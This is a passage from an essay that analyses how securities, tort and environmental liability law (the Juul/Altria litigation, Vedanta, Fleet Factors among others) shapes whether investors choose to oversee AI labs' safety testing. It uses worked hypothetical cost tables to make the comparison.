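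Courts have not always been so demanding. The plaintiffs in *Paracor* also sued Casablanca's chairman, Burton Burton. He had not read the 500-page bond offering document because he thought it too long and complex, and he had asked the company's president to check it. The judges held that he was not a controlling person for the bond sale, and that his lack of involvement was also enough to prove his good faith. That is difficult to reconcile with the jury instruction. An investor's lawyers could cite Burton as evidence that leaving a long report unread is legally safer than reading it.

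A controlling person risks more liability by approving a fraudulent document than by failing to read it. Graves cites Ninth Circuit cases that deny the good-faith defence to a controlling person who approved fraudulent conduct, even without knowing it was fraudulent. A controlling investor therefore has more reason to be wary of approving a lab's statements to shareholders than of inspecting its tests.

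As worded, section 15 protects an uninformed investor more than section 20(a) does, because an investor that never asked about the tests may have had no reason to think the lab was lying. But *Hollinger* treated the defences in the two sections as the same, so an investor in the Ninth Circuit may not be able to rely on the difference.

Section 11 of the 1933 Act contains a stricter version of the same idea. It makes a company liable for a materially false registration statement even if the company was not at fault. The company's directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can prove due diligence, which means that they investigated reasonably and therefore had good reason to believe the statement was true. For parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, they only need to show that they had no reason to believe those parts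 were false.

A director cannot satisfy section 11 by staying uninformed. In Escott v. BarChris (1968), a New York judge held a director of a bowling-alley builder liable even though he had joined the board only about a month before the company's bond sale. He had relied on others' assurances and checked almost nothing himself. Section 11 encourages investigation more reliably than section 20(a) does, because it specifies in advance who must investigate and does not let them benefit from ignorance.

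Section 11 liability can still discourage people from becoming directors. In 2019 the Third Circuit ruled in Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals that non-voting board observers do not share this liability. An investor that wants to hear a listed lab's board discussions can therefore avoid the liability by taking an observer's seat, as Microsoft did at OpenAI's nonprofit, but it gives up a vote on the board.

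### Which rule produces more oversight

To compare the two approaches, suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab's safety statements are false, and that a controlling investor can halve that chance by spending $20 million on supervision. If the statements are false, shareholders would win $4 billion, and the investor would pay all of it if held liable.

If the statements are false, an investor without control has a 1% chance of being held liable. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a controlling investor has an 80% chance if it did not supervise the lab and a 20% chance if it did. Where plaintiffs must prove culpable participation, a controlling investor's chance is 5% without supervision and 10% with it, because an investor that supervises is more likely to have known that something was wrong. The table shows the investor's expected damages plus the cost of supervision.

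| The investor's choice | Ninth Circuit's rule | Culpable participation required |
|---|---|---|
| Declines control | $4 million | $4 million |
| Takes control and supervises | $60 million | $40 million |
| Takes control and does not supervise | $320 million | $20 million |

Supervision also protects the value of the investor's shares. If false statements would eventually cost the investor $1 billion on its stake, halving their likelihood saves it $50 million in expectation. Where plaintiffs must prove culpable participation, taking control and supervising costs $36 million more than declining control. That is less than the saving, so the investor takes control and supervises. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the extra cost is $56 million, which exceeds the saving, so the investor declines control.

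The result is different for an investor that already has control and cannot give it up. Suppose it would lose only $300 million on its stake, so that supervising saves it $15 million. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, it supervises, because failing to do so would cost it another $260 million. Where plaintiffs must prove culpable participation, supervising adds $20 million to its costs and saves only $15 million, so it does not supervise.

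Graves wants every circuit to adopt the Ninth Circuit's approach because it would push officers and directors to monitor their companies. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's observation that some firms limit what they can see of a third party's affairs so they can later claim ignorance. Requiring supervision makes that tactic much less useful. The argument is convincing for a chief executive, who cannot do the job without control, but weaker for an outside investor, because a stricter rule for controlling persons gives the investor more reason not to become one.

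However, the figures apply only to rights that amount to control. An investor could avoid the problem by taking a narrower right, and *Paracor* suggests that investors have a fair amount of room to do so.

### Investors and suppliers without control

Shareholders have very little chance of recovering money from a company that helped a fraud without controlling the wrongdoer. In Central Bank of Denver (1994), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot sue anyone for aiding and abetting securities fraud under the 1934 Act's main antifraud provision. The bank was trustee for the holders of bonds secured by land in Colorado Springs. The bonds' underwriter warned it that the land appraisal might be out of date, and the bank's own appraiser thought the values optimistic. The bank still agreed with the developer to delay an independent review until after a new bond sale, and the bonds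 defaulted before the review was finished.

The bank is uncomfortably similar to an investor that agrees to postpone a safety check until after a model's release. It escaped liability even though it had been warned. Before this decision, a funder could be liable without being a controlling person. In *Metge*, according to the opinion on Justia, the appeals court held that a bank was not liable as a controlling person but revived the claim that it had aided and abetted the fraud.

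In Stoneridge (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for two suppliers that had taken part in sham transactions with the cable company Charter, because Charter's shareholders had not relied on anything the suppliers did. Charter overpaid the suppliers by $20 for each set-top box, and they returned the money by buying advertising from Charter, which made its revenue look higher. Money also flows both ways when cloud companies invest in labs that then spend heavily on their services. That does not make the transactions shams, but if a lab misdescribed such a deal to its shareholders, its cloud partner could rely on Stoneridge.

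In Janus (2011), the Court held that only someone with ultimate control over a statement "makes" it. Roth (2015) explains that an investment adviser was therefore not liable for misleading prospectuses issued by a fund it managed, because the fund had final control over their contents. An investor that suggests changes to a lab's safety report is probably protected for the same reason. It would face more risk if it knowingly passed false statements on to other investors, which the Court held in Lorenzo v. SEC (2019) can itself be fraud.

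The SEC can still sue those who aid and abet, and state law may allow private claims for helping a fraud. Such claims usually require knowledge, which an investor that has read a lab's tests would find harder to deny. But *Paracor* notes that in New York a company's inaction alone does not make it an aider and abettor.

### A listed lab whose safety statements are false

Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After a disaster, shareholders would struggle to claim that they had not been warned AI was dangerous. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing considerably understates the danger. A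 general warning also would not excuse a specific falsehood, such as a claim that a model had passed a test it had failed.

Skadden (2025) explains that in Macquarie, the Supreme Court held that a company violates Rule 10b-5(b) by making a false statement or telling a half-truth, but not by a "pure omission". Selective disclosure, such as publishing only good test results, is therefore riskier for a lab than silence. Section 11 is broader because it also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules required the lab to include in its registration statement.

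False assurances about safety can lead to a claim against powerful shareholders. In the Ninth Circuit's *No. 84 Employer-Teamster v. America West Holding* (2003), shareholders alleged that the airline America West had misled them about its aircraft maintenance after repeated warnings from the federal aviation regulator. They also sued the investment firm TPG and Continental Airlines, which together held most of a class of stock with 50 votes a share. An agreement let the controlling shareholders choose nine of the fifteen directors, and the plaintiffs accused them of selling more than $67 million of stock while the public was unaware of the maintenance problems. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Supreme Court Turns Away America West's Securities Fraud Suit* (2003).

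At Anthropic, the founders' company most resembles TPG because it has a majority of the general votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust might also count as a controlling person because it elects most of the board. The Trust would then need the good-faith defence, and a record of questioning the lab's safety claims would help it more than a record of deferring to them.

Amazon and Google are much less exposed to control-person liability. Together they hold more stock than the bank in *Metge* did, but their stock carries no ordinary voting rights. Shareholders would have to argue that the two companies control Anthropic through computing power and money, which would be hard. Britain's competition regulator found that even Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy, and courts in the Second Circuit do not treat influence as control.

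A minority investor with only a right to veto unsafe releases would probably not be a controlling person either, because it could block a release but not decide what the lab does instead. *Creditor Control and Lender Liability* quotes a similar distinction from agency law, under which a creditor that merely vetoes some of a debtor's business decisions does not become responsible for the debtor's obligations, while one that takes over the debtor's management does. Shareholders could reply that releasing models is a lab's whole business, so a veto over releases is power over its most important policy. That argument would be stronger if the investor routinely used the veto to bargain over products and prices.

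Even then, the wrong in a securities case is the false statement, and a veto over releases gives the investor no power over what the lab tells its shareholders. Under the Seventh Circuit's *Donohoe v. Consol. Operating & Prod. Corp* (1994), the investor must have actually exercised general control over the lab and been able to control the specific activity that broke the law. An investor with a safety veto would probably meet neither condition. Its lawyers could reduce the remaining risk by making sure it doesn't help draft the lab's financial filings.

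Insider trading rules may give an investor another reason not to read a lab's test results. Someone who receives important confidential information from a listed company generally cannot trade its shares until the information is public or out of date, so an investor that saw an alarming result could be unable to sell just when it most wanted to. Amazon could tolerate this fairly easily because it depends on a long commercial relationship with Anthropic, but a hedge fund might prefer not to see the tests at all.

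## Tort: Altria and Juul, parent companies, and those who hire contractors

Securities law can compensate a lab's shareholders, but people injured by a model will mostly have to sue in tort. The closest precedent for such a suit against a strategic investor is the litigation over Altria's stake in Juul. In December 2018 Altria, which owns the American maker of Marlboro cigarettes, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, an e-cigarette company whose products had become popular with teenagers. Thousands of users and more than a thousand school districts sued over youth addiction, and Altria went to trial before settling. Like Microsoft at OpenAI, Altria was a minority owner that also did business with the company.

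### What Altria bought

Altria's shares in Juul carried no votes at first. Altria's *Form 8-K* (2018), the notice it filed with the SEC when it signed the deal, explains that they would become voting shares once the deal cleared antitrust review. Altria would then have 35% of the votes and could choose a third of Juul's directors. Until then, it could send one observer to board meetings. It also had a right to certain information and could veto some transactions, such as a sale of control of Juul or a large sale of shares to one of Altria's competitors. The vetoes summarized in the filing protect the value of Altria's investment, and none covers Juul's products or advertising.

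Altria also agreed to provide services to Juul for an initial six years, at cost plus 3%. It would help with distribution, shelf space in shops, advertising on and inside cigarette packs, and relations with regulators. The services also included youth vaping prevention, so the same contract committed Altria to some safety work and to helping Juul sell more e-cigarettes.

In September 2019 K.C. Crosthwaite, Altria's chief growth officer, left to become Juul's chief executive. Another Altria executive soon took charge of Juul's dealings with regulators.

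The FTC sued to undo the deal in April 2020, arguing that it reduced competition. Altria converted its shares into voting shares that November, but announced that it would vote only as a passive investor and would not appoint directors while the FTC's case was pending. Altria linked this restraint to the antitrust case, although by then it also faced many lawsuits over Juul's marketing. This is some evidence that merger control matters more than tort liability when investors decide how much power to use.

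### The claims that reached a jury

San Francisco's school district sued for negligence, public nuisance and racketeering in the first of the federal cases to go to trial. Juul, its founders and several of its directors had already settled, so Altria was the only defendant left. Altria asked Judge William Orrick to rule in its favor without a full trial, and he refused (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Motions for Summary Judgment and Remaining Motions in Limine*, 2023).

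On negligence, Orrick found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Altria did not "simply invest" in Juul but "substantially directed or aided in the injurious activities". The evidence included Juul's use of social media and other marketing that Altria allegedly knew was reaching schoolchildren. Because Orrick wrote "or", the school district might have won by proving that Altria helped Juul, even if Altria never directed it.

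The nuisance claim concerned vaping in schools, which the district said Juul had caused and Altria had contributed to. Orrick let the claim continue. He thought Altria's objections to how much the district could recover were "weighty" but put off deciding them until after the trial. The district had agreed to drop a separate gross negligence claim.

Control mattered most to the racketeering claim. The federal racketeering statute, known as RICO, lets people sue for three times the harm to their business or property. The Supreme Court held in Reves v. Ernst & Young (1993) that a defendant must have taken some part in operating or managing the enterprise that broke the law, not just been useful to it. Orrick found disputes over how much Altria controlled Juul and whether it shared Juul's intentions. He added that Altria could argue after the trial that the evidence of control was too weak.

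The plaintiffs also accused Altria of its own wrongdoing. In October 2018 its chief executive told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that Altria would withdraw its pod-based e-cigarettes because such products had contributed to the rise in teenage vaping. Two months later Altria bought a third of Juul, which dominated the market for pod-based e-cigarettes. The plaintiffs alleged that Altria also helped persuade the FDA to leave mint flavors on sale. Orrick did not decide whether the constitutional protection for lobbying covered any of the conduct in the case.

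Before investing, Altria had hired a consultancy, Greenleaf Health, to examine Juul's regulatory position. Orrick's order allowed the school district to use the consultants' report against Altria as if it were Altria's own statement. He had already ruled that parts of it could help show what Altria knew and intended. This risk is harder for investors to avoid than the risk from a seat on a safety board, because it would be unwise to spend $12.8 billion without investigating first. An investor that refuses all later oversight still has to account for what it learned before it signed, so its lawyers may ask the consultants to put less in writing.

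Orrick decided only that a reasonable jury could find that Altria had done something wrong, and the parties settled before the jury reached a verdict. We therefore can't say how much of Altria's exposure came from controlling Juul, how much from helping it and how much from Altria's own acts. But help probably mattered a great deal, because Altria stayed in the case even though it had no votes for nearly two years after it invested. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic either. That protects them fairly well from liability as controlling persons in securities law, but it would be a much weaker defense against a claim that they negligently helped Anthropic distribute a dangerous model.

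The plaintiffs had a stronger case about control against Nicholas Pritzker and Riaz Valani, two early Juul investors who sat on its board. They allegedly joined an executive committee that took over much of the company's management in late 2015, a few months after Juul's launch. Both were among the directors who settled before the trial. The allegations resemble those against Napster's backers more than those against Veoh's, because the plaintiffs accused Pritzker and Valani of running the company, not merely attending its board meetings.

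### What Juul cost Altria

In May 2023, just after the school district had finished presenting its case, Altria agreed to pay $235 million to settle at least 6,000 cases, including about 4,500 personal injury claims and 1,400 claims by school districts. That is less than $40,000 a case on average. Altria called the claims meritless and said it wanted to avoid the uncertainty and expense of more litigation. Orrick gave the settlement final approval in March 2024, according to *Vaping litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

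The deal left out three cases brought by state attorneys general. One of them, Minnesota's, had gone through a three-week trial that spring. Juul and Altria settled it by agreeing to pay a combined $60.5 million and make internal documents public (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Minnesota settles lawsuit against Juul and Altria for $60.5 million*, 2023). Publication might worry some investors more than the payment, since other plaintiffs can read the documents.

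Altria lost more than 50 times as much on its Juul shares as it paid to settle the 6,000 cases. Carrier Management (2023) reports that the stake was worth $250 million by December 2022, down from $12.8 billion. The loss had several causes, including new regulation and falling sales, so it does not show how much Juul's marketing to teenagers alone cost Altria. Still, the stake gave Altria a much bigger financial reason than the lawsuits did to worry about what Juul was doing.

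Altria's loss is a problem for the worked example, which assumes that an investor with a large enough stake will want to prevent a disaster. Altria had a very large stake, expertise in selling nicotine and a contract to help prevent youth vaping, but it still lost nearly all of its investment. One explanation is that it invested too late, since teenage vaping had already surged in 2018. Another is that sales to teenagers were part of what made Juul look valuable. A lab's investor could face the same conflict if the model that worried the lab's safety staff also brought in the most customers.

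Altria gave up its stake in Juul on March 3, 2023, in exchange for a license to some of Juul's heated-tobacco technology. According to Altria and Juul Labs' *Respondents' Motion to Take Official Notice and to Dismiss This Litigation* (2023), they also ended their agreements on services and shareholder rights. They asked the FTC to drop its antitrust case, arguing that there was nothing left to undo. But Altria still faced claims over its earlier conduct, and within weeks it was on trial over Juul's marketing.

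Less oversight would probably not have made Altria much safer. Orrick's order does not mention Altria's board observer or its right to information. If Altria had given these up but still helped Juul with distribution and regulators, the school district could have brought almost the same case. Altria would have had a much better argument that it had simply invested if it had kept them but sold Juul no services. The effect of the youth-prevention work is harder to judge. A plaintiff could use it to show that Altria knew about the problem and had taken on part of the job of solving it, while Altria could use it as evidence of reasonable care if it had done the work properly.

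An investor's lawyers could reasonably conclude from the case that the safest course is to give the company only money. That advice is of little use to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which invest in labs largely to supply them and sell their models. Because they will be helping the labs anyway, they gain less from refusing to look at safety tests than an investor that provides only money would.

### Parent companies in English law

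English courts have considered more directly whether a company that supervises another owes a duty to people the other company harms. Their cases mostly involve parent companies, which have far more power over a subsidiary than Amazon has over Anthropic, but the courts' reasoning does not depend on majority ownership.

Chandler v. Cape (2012) was an early success for claimants. David Chandler had developed asbestosis after working for a subsidiary of Cape, an asbestos company. The Court of Appeal held that Cape itself owed him a duty of care, partly because it knew more than the subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos dust and employed a doctor responsible for health across the group. Holly (2019), in *Zambian farmers can take Vedanta to court over water pollution*, notes that claimants in several later cases against British parent companies relied on the decision.

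In one of those cases, Vedanta v. Lungowe (2019), 1,826 Zambians living near the Nchanga copper mine sued its operator, Konkola Copper Mines, and Konkola's British parent, Vedanta. They alleged that the mine had repeatedly discharged toxic waste into their rivers since 2005. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* stresses that the Supreme Court was deciding only whether English courts could hear the case. To do that, it had to ask whether the claimants had an arguable case against Vedanta.

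The Court held unanimously that they did. White & Case's *Supreme Court finds that UK domiciled parent company may owe duty* explains that a parent does not owe outsiders a duty merely because it is a parent, and that there is no fixed list of situations in which it does. According to Ashfords' *When may a parent company be liable*, a duty depends on how far, and in what way, the parent used its chance to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the subsidiary's management of the relevant activity. Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, said that owning a company's shares may let a parent take control of its operations but does not oblige it to.

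In copyright, the H. L. Green department stores were liable because they could have supervised the record concession, whether or not they did. The rule in Vedanta is close to the opposite, since an unused power creates no duty by itself. English law therefore gives an investor little reason to refuse an oversight right but some reason to leave it unused.

Two years later the Supreme Court applied the same approach in Okpabi v. Shell (2021). More than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta said leaks from pipelines run by Shell's Nigerian subsidiary had ruined their land and water. The Court of Appeal had rejected the claim against the parent two to one. The majority thought Shell's detailed safety and environmental standards were ordinary for a large corporate group and did not show that the parent controlled the pipelines.

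The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that the lower courts had judged the evidence too early, before Shell had disclosed the relevant internal documents, and that group-wide policies can create a duty. It also called control "just a starting point". A subsidiary may remain formally in charge while its parent's staff manage part of its work, so the parent's duty depends on who manages that work in practice. Like Vedanta, the ruling allowed the claim to go ahead without deciding that the parent was liable.

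Because the Vedanta test includes the word "advise", it could apply to an investor with no veto. If Microsoft's engineers read a lab's test results and recommend a fix, they have advised on how the lab makes its model safe. A duty of care would require them to do this competently, and they would be liable only if their carelessness caused harm. But an investor that never reads the results has no such duty.

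### Does English law reward distance?

Critics of this approach can argue that it puts legal risk on the kind of parent company most people would prefer to have near their homes. A parent that writes safety standards, trains its subsidiary's staff and checks their work may owe a duty to the subsidiary's neighbors, while one that collects dividends without overseeing the work probably does not.

The usual reply is that a parent may also be liable if it claims to supervise its subsidiaries and does not. Ashfords lists this with two other examples, issuing faulty safety guidelines and taking steps to make subsidiaries follow the parent's policies. In Vedanta, the claimants relied heavily on the company's own publications, in which Vedanta had discussed problems at the Zambian mine and said that its board oversaw its subsidiaries' environmental performance. Lord Briggs thought this material was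 enough to make the claim arguable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

The reply is sound but limited. Large companies like to tell customers and governments that they are responsible owners, and the rule makes it legally risky to say so falsely. For example, Microsoft described its safety reviews in a 2023 paper for the British government. If a model was released without those reviews, just as the early GPT-4 was tested in India without going through the joint board, and it hurt someone in England, the paper would be obvious evidence in court.

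However, the rule does nothing about an investor that stays uninvolved and says nothing. Such an investor gives up the reputation for responsibility but avoids both kinds of liability. A mining group can't easily do this, because it has to manage the risks of mines it owns outright. A fund with 5% of a lab can do it much more easily, because nobody expects it to have opinions on model testing.

Ashfords draws a different lesson, that parents should supervise their subsidiaries carefully. That is sound advice for a company that will supervise anyway. But the same cases could support advice to supervise less, and the choice probably depends on how much the company stands to lose if the subsidiary causes a disaster.

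### BHP and the Mariana dam

In November 2025, the High Court in London gave judgment in a far larger claim, against the mining group BHP. More than 600,000 claimants, including individuals, businesses and Brazilian towns, had sued over the 2015 collapse of the Fundão dam near Mariana in Brazil. The collapse killed 19 people and sent mining waste hundreds of kilometers down the Doce river to the Atlantic. Samarco, the company that ran the dam, was a joint venture owned equally by BHP and another mining group, Vale.

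Mrs Justice O'Farrell held BHP liable under Brazilian law, so her judgment is not a precedent on the duty in Vedanta, though it deals with many of the same kinds of facts about who supervised whom. Brazil's environmental statute makes polluters strictly liable and defines a polluter as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for the activity that does the damage. O'Farrell found that BHP met this definition because it controlled Samarco together with Vale and had been involved in Samarco's operations and in managing the dam's risks.

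She also found BHP at fault under Brazil's civil code. There had been signs that the dam was unstable and the danger was foreseeable, but Samarco kept raising the dam until it failed. BHP said it would appeal. The judgment left the amount of damages to a second trial.

The two grounds give an investor different incentives, much as the Adams estate's negligence and strict liability claims do for Microsoft. A shareholder that insisted on stopping the work might have prevented the collapse. Once the dam had failed, however, a record of careful oversight could have helped BHP only against the finding of fault.

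Control was also easier to prove in BHP's case because BHP and Vale had a shareholders' agreement and ran Samarco jointly. Nobody had alleged such an agreement among Veoh's investors.

BHP probably could not have protected itself in Brazil by leaving the dam's oversight to others. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has interpreted the environmental statute to cover people who finance a polluting activity or benefit from it, as well as those who carry it out. Under that interpretation, a half-owner might have to pay even if it never looked at the dam. An investor gains less from avoiding oversight under such a rule than in England, where owning shares creates no duty.

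### Hiring a contractor and keeping some control

A lab is not a subsidiary of its cloud partners, and in some ways it resembles their contractor. Microsoft and Amazon pay for models that they offer to their own customers, and they leave most of the development to the lab. American law on hiring contractors is therefore a useful comparison, although courts might not apply it to an investment.

A company is generally not liable for a contractor's torts, as Arlen and MacLeod's argument about contractors assumes. One exception is in section 414 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. It covers someone who hires an independent contractor but keeps control of part of the work. If they fail to use that control with reasonable care, they are liable for the physical harm this causes to anyone they owed a duty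 of care.

The official comment on section 414 is surprisingly favorable to overseers. Under it, "a general right to order the work stopped or resumed" is not enough to count as retained control, and neither is a right to inspect progress, receive reports or make suggestions that the contractor can ignore. The hirer must keep enough control that the contractor is not entirely free to do the work in its own way. The right in the opening example, to inspect safety tests and delay a release, looks much like the rights that fall short, so a lawyer relying on the comment could advise the investor to sign.

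The comment is about a general right over the work, and courts have disagreed about hirers that keep specific authority over safety. If the lab has to run extra tests that the investor chooses, or can't release anything until the investor's engineers approve, it is no longer entirely free to work in its own way. The most useful oversight rights are therefore also the most likely to fall within section 414.

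### California's narrower rule

California's Supreme Court dealt with authority over safety in Hooker v. Department of Transportation (2002). The state's transportation department, Caltrans, had hired a contractor to build an overpass. A crane operator employed by the contractor sometimes pulled in the crane's outriggers, which keep it from tipping, so that vehicles could pass. One day he swung the boom without putting them back out, and the crane tipped over and killed him.

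His widow argued that Caltrans had kept control over safety at the site. The agency's manual made its staff responsible for spotting dangerous conditions, and they had the power to stop the work and knew that vehicles were using the overpass. Under a broad reading of section 414, a jury could have asked whether Caltrans used its power with reasonable care, and might well have decided that a careful agency would have closed the overpass to traffic.

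The court ruled for Caltrans. It held that a hirer that keeps control over safety is liable to a contractor's employee only if the way it exercised that control "affirmatively contributed" to the injury. Caltrans had at most permitted the practice of pulling in the outriggers to let traffic through, and had not told the crane operator to do it.

The court said that a hirer can still be liable for failing to act, for example if it promises to take a particular safety measure and then negligently fails to do so. The English rule on companies that claim to supervise but do not is similar, since in both situations other people may have left a precaution to the company that said it would take it. In Sandoval v. Qualcomm (2021), the California court confirmed that a hirer is liable on this basis only if it actually exercised its retained control and this contributed to the injury.

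Hooker's rule penalizes oversight less than a test of whether the overseer used its control carefully enough. Under that test, a plaintiff can nearly always look back after a disaster and name an inspection the overseer should have made or a warning it should have taken more seriously. Under Hooker, liability depends on whether the overseer's intervention helped to cause the harm, so an overseer that looked hard and missed something has a good defense.

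The investor in the worked example has $10 billion to lose on its stake. Suppose that under a broad version of section 414, a court would hold it liable in 60% of disasters if it had an oversight right and ignored it, and in 55% if it used the right, because juries often give little credit to an inspector who missed the problem. Under Hooker's rule, suppose the figures are 5% if it ignored the right, the same as if it had none, and 10% if it used the right, because an investor's instructions will occasionally make things worse. The table shows the investor's total expected cost, including losses on its stake.

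| The investor's choice | Broad version of section 414 | Hooker's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the right | $220 million | $220 million |
| Takes the right and uses it | $230 million | $140 million |
| Takes the right and leaves it unused | $440 million | $220 million |

Under the broad rule, the investor saves $10 million by declining the right, whereas under Hooker's rule it saves $80 million by taking the right and using it. Oversight costs the same and prevents as many disasters under both rules. The rules differ only in how often a court holds the investor liable for a disaster that its oversight did not prevent.

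The narrower rule can discourage oversight when the overseer has no stake in the lab. Under Hooker's rule, a cloud partner without shares in the lab would face $20 million in expected damages if it ignored its oversight right. Using the right would cost it $40 million, half of that for inspectors, so it would not use it. Under the broad rule, ignoring a right it already held would cost $240 million and using it $130 million, so it would send in the inspectors. Investors are thus more likely to accept oversight rights under Hooker's rule, but a partner that already holds such a right has less reason to use it.

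How much the rule would help a lab's investors in California is also uncertain. Hooker involved a contractor's injured employee, and such employees can usually claim workers' compensation, insurance that pays without proof of fault. The court thought it would be unfair for the hirer to owe full damages when the contractor, which was more to blame, owed only these limited benefits. A stranger harmed by an AI model has no equivalent insurance, so a court could decide that this reason for protecting the hirer does not apply.

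## Superfund: lenders who monitored polluters

Court decisions show when judges will hold an overseer liable, but not whether the threat of liability makes companies oversee less. The best evidence on that comes from American environmental law. Between 1990 and 1998, courts and Congress changed how easily the government could make lenders and parent companies pay for other companies' pollution, and the changes mattered more in some states than in others. Economists later compared factories in the affected states with factories elsewhere. Although the rules were not assigned at random, these comparisons come closest to an experimental test of the advice that the investor's lawyers gave in the opening example.

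Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund) in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial landfill at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. The act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a contaminated site and recover the cost from the site's owners and operators, past or present, and from companies that transported the waste or arranged for its disposal. All are strictly liable, and one that contributed very little may have to pay for the whole clean-up. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) puts the average cost of a clean-up in 1995 at $25 million to $30 million. Polluters are often bankrupt by the time the EPA gets involved, so the agency has good reason to seek payment from others with more money.

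A mortgage on a factory gives a bank some of the legal marks of ownership, so the bank can count as an owner. In the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress therefore exempted anyone who holds "indicia of ownership primarily to protect his security interest" "without participating in the management" of the facility. A security interest is a lender's claim on the borrower's property if the borrower does not repay. Congress did not define participating in management, and courts soon disagreed about what it meant.

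### The lender that could have intervened

Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth printer in Georgia, borrowed from a finance company called Fleet Factors and gave it a security interest in the plant. Printing stopped in February 1981. Fleet later hired an auctioneer to sell some of the equipment and allegedly hired a contractor to remove the rest. In January 1984 the EPA found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos at the plant. It spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them, and the government sued Fleet and Swainsboro's two main shareholders.

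In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), Fleet relied on a 1985 decision by a trial judge in Pennsylvania, who had protected lenders that involved themselves in a company's finances but not in its daily operations. Judge Kravitch of the Eleventh Circuit rejected that distinction. She held that a lender could be liable if its role in a company's financial management showed "a capacity to influence the corporation's treatment of hazardous wastes". A lender could be liable without running the plant or making any decision about waste, as long as it could affect those decisions "if it so chose".

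Kravitch could have ruled against Fleet on a narrower test. According to the government, Fleet had set prices for Swainsboro's inventory, decided when to lay off employees and controlled access to the plant. There was also evidence that it had stopped Swainsboro from selling several barrels of chemicals, which then stayed at the plant until the EPA came. She sent the case back for trial on these facts. But the sentence about capacity worried lenders that had done none of this, because almost any lender can influence a borrower that needs its money.

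She had dismissed as "unfounded" the concern that lenders would keep their distance from polluters. She expected lenders to investigate a company's waste systems before lending and to charge more if the systems were poor. Lenders that already had broad influence would have "a strong incentive to address hazardous waste problems" because they would be liable anyway. In 1963, Kaufman had made the same argument about department stores.

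Kravitch also wrote that nothing in her opinion should stop a lender from "monitoring any aspect of a debtor's business". The rule was therefore more lenient than its reputation suggests, since a lender could inspect a plant without becoming liable. The difficulty was that she also wanted lenders to require proper waste treatment as a condition of further loans, and a lender whose demands are obeyed has shown a capacity to influence the company.

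At the hearing, Kravitch asked whether a lender that repaired a plant's roof could ignore asbestos that the repair dislodged. Fleet's lawyer replied that a lender that took over the repair had "opened a potential pandora's box", which covered that asbestos and anything else under the roof. A lender that got this answer from its own lawyer would probably not repair the roof.

### Lenders' complaints and the 1996 Act

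After the case returned to the Southern District of Georgia, the court remarked in *US v. Fleet Factors* that the new test had "stirred the financial community". *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* (Burcat, Shorey and colleagues, 1991) described a "major impact on the lending industry". *Managing Lender Liability* (Leas and Hannaman, 2025) quotes a prediction that banks would become "even more reluctant to lend", including to companies without obvious environmental problems. According to the same prediction, banks would also be less willing to help struggling borrowers, so more companies would go bankrupt and old industrial sites would stand empty.

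Predictions like these are weak evidence, because lenders had reason to exaggerate while asking for protection. British banks were less sure how they would react to similar laws. In 1999, edie's *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies* reported research in which they disagreed on whether liability would lead them to raise or lower interest rates. A bank might raise rates to cover its risk, or lower them to persuade borrowers to spend more on preventing pollution.

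The Eleventh Circuit's rule was binding only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The Ninth Circuit took a different view the same year in Bergsoe, a case about a lead recycling plant. Under that decision, according to an Environmental Law Reporter summary (1990), a creditor must exercise "actual management authority" before it can be liable. A bank with borrowers in both Georgia and California therefore faced two different rules.

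In April 1992 the EPA tried to settle the matter with a regulation. It defined participation in management as actual participation, not the ability to influence the company or an unused right to control it, according to a later Fleet Factors ruling in the Environmental Law Reporter (1993). Several states and associations of chemical manufacturers challenged the regulation. The chemical companies presumably saw that if lenders escaped liability, fewer parties would share the bill. In Kelley v. EPA (1994), a federal appeals court struck the regulation down because the courts, not the EPA, had the power to decide who was liable.

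Congress then adopted much the same rule in a September 1996 statute that Bellon calls the Lender Liability Act. A lender now counts as participating in management only if it is "actually participating in the management or operational affairs" of a facility. The definition excludes "merely having the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control". A lender still loses its protection if it "exercises decisionmaking control over the environmental compliance" of the facility and so takes on responsibility for handling the waste, or if it runs the facility's operations much as a manager would.

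The Act also lists what a lender can do without losing its exemption, as long as its actions do not amount to running the plant or its environmental compliance. The lender can write environmental conditions into a loan and enforce them, carry out "1 or more inspections", give advice to prevent a default, and require the borrower to clean up a leak. The table shows roughly when a lender could lose its exemption under each rule.

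| What the lender does | Fleet Factors (1990) | The 1996 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the plant | Keeps the exemption | Keeps the exemption |
| Makes a clean-up a condition of the loan | Unclear | Keeps the exemption |
| Has broad financial influence but ignores the waste | Loses it | Keeps the exemption |
| Takes over decisions about waste | Loses it | Loses it |

The Act made it safer for a lender to demand a clean-up, but also safer for an influential lender to ignore the waste. It did not require lenders to inspect anything in return.

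### What happened to pollution after lenders got their protection

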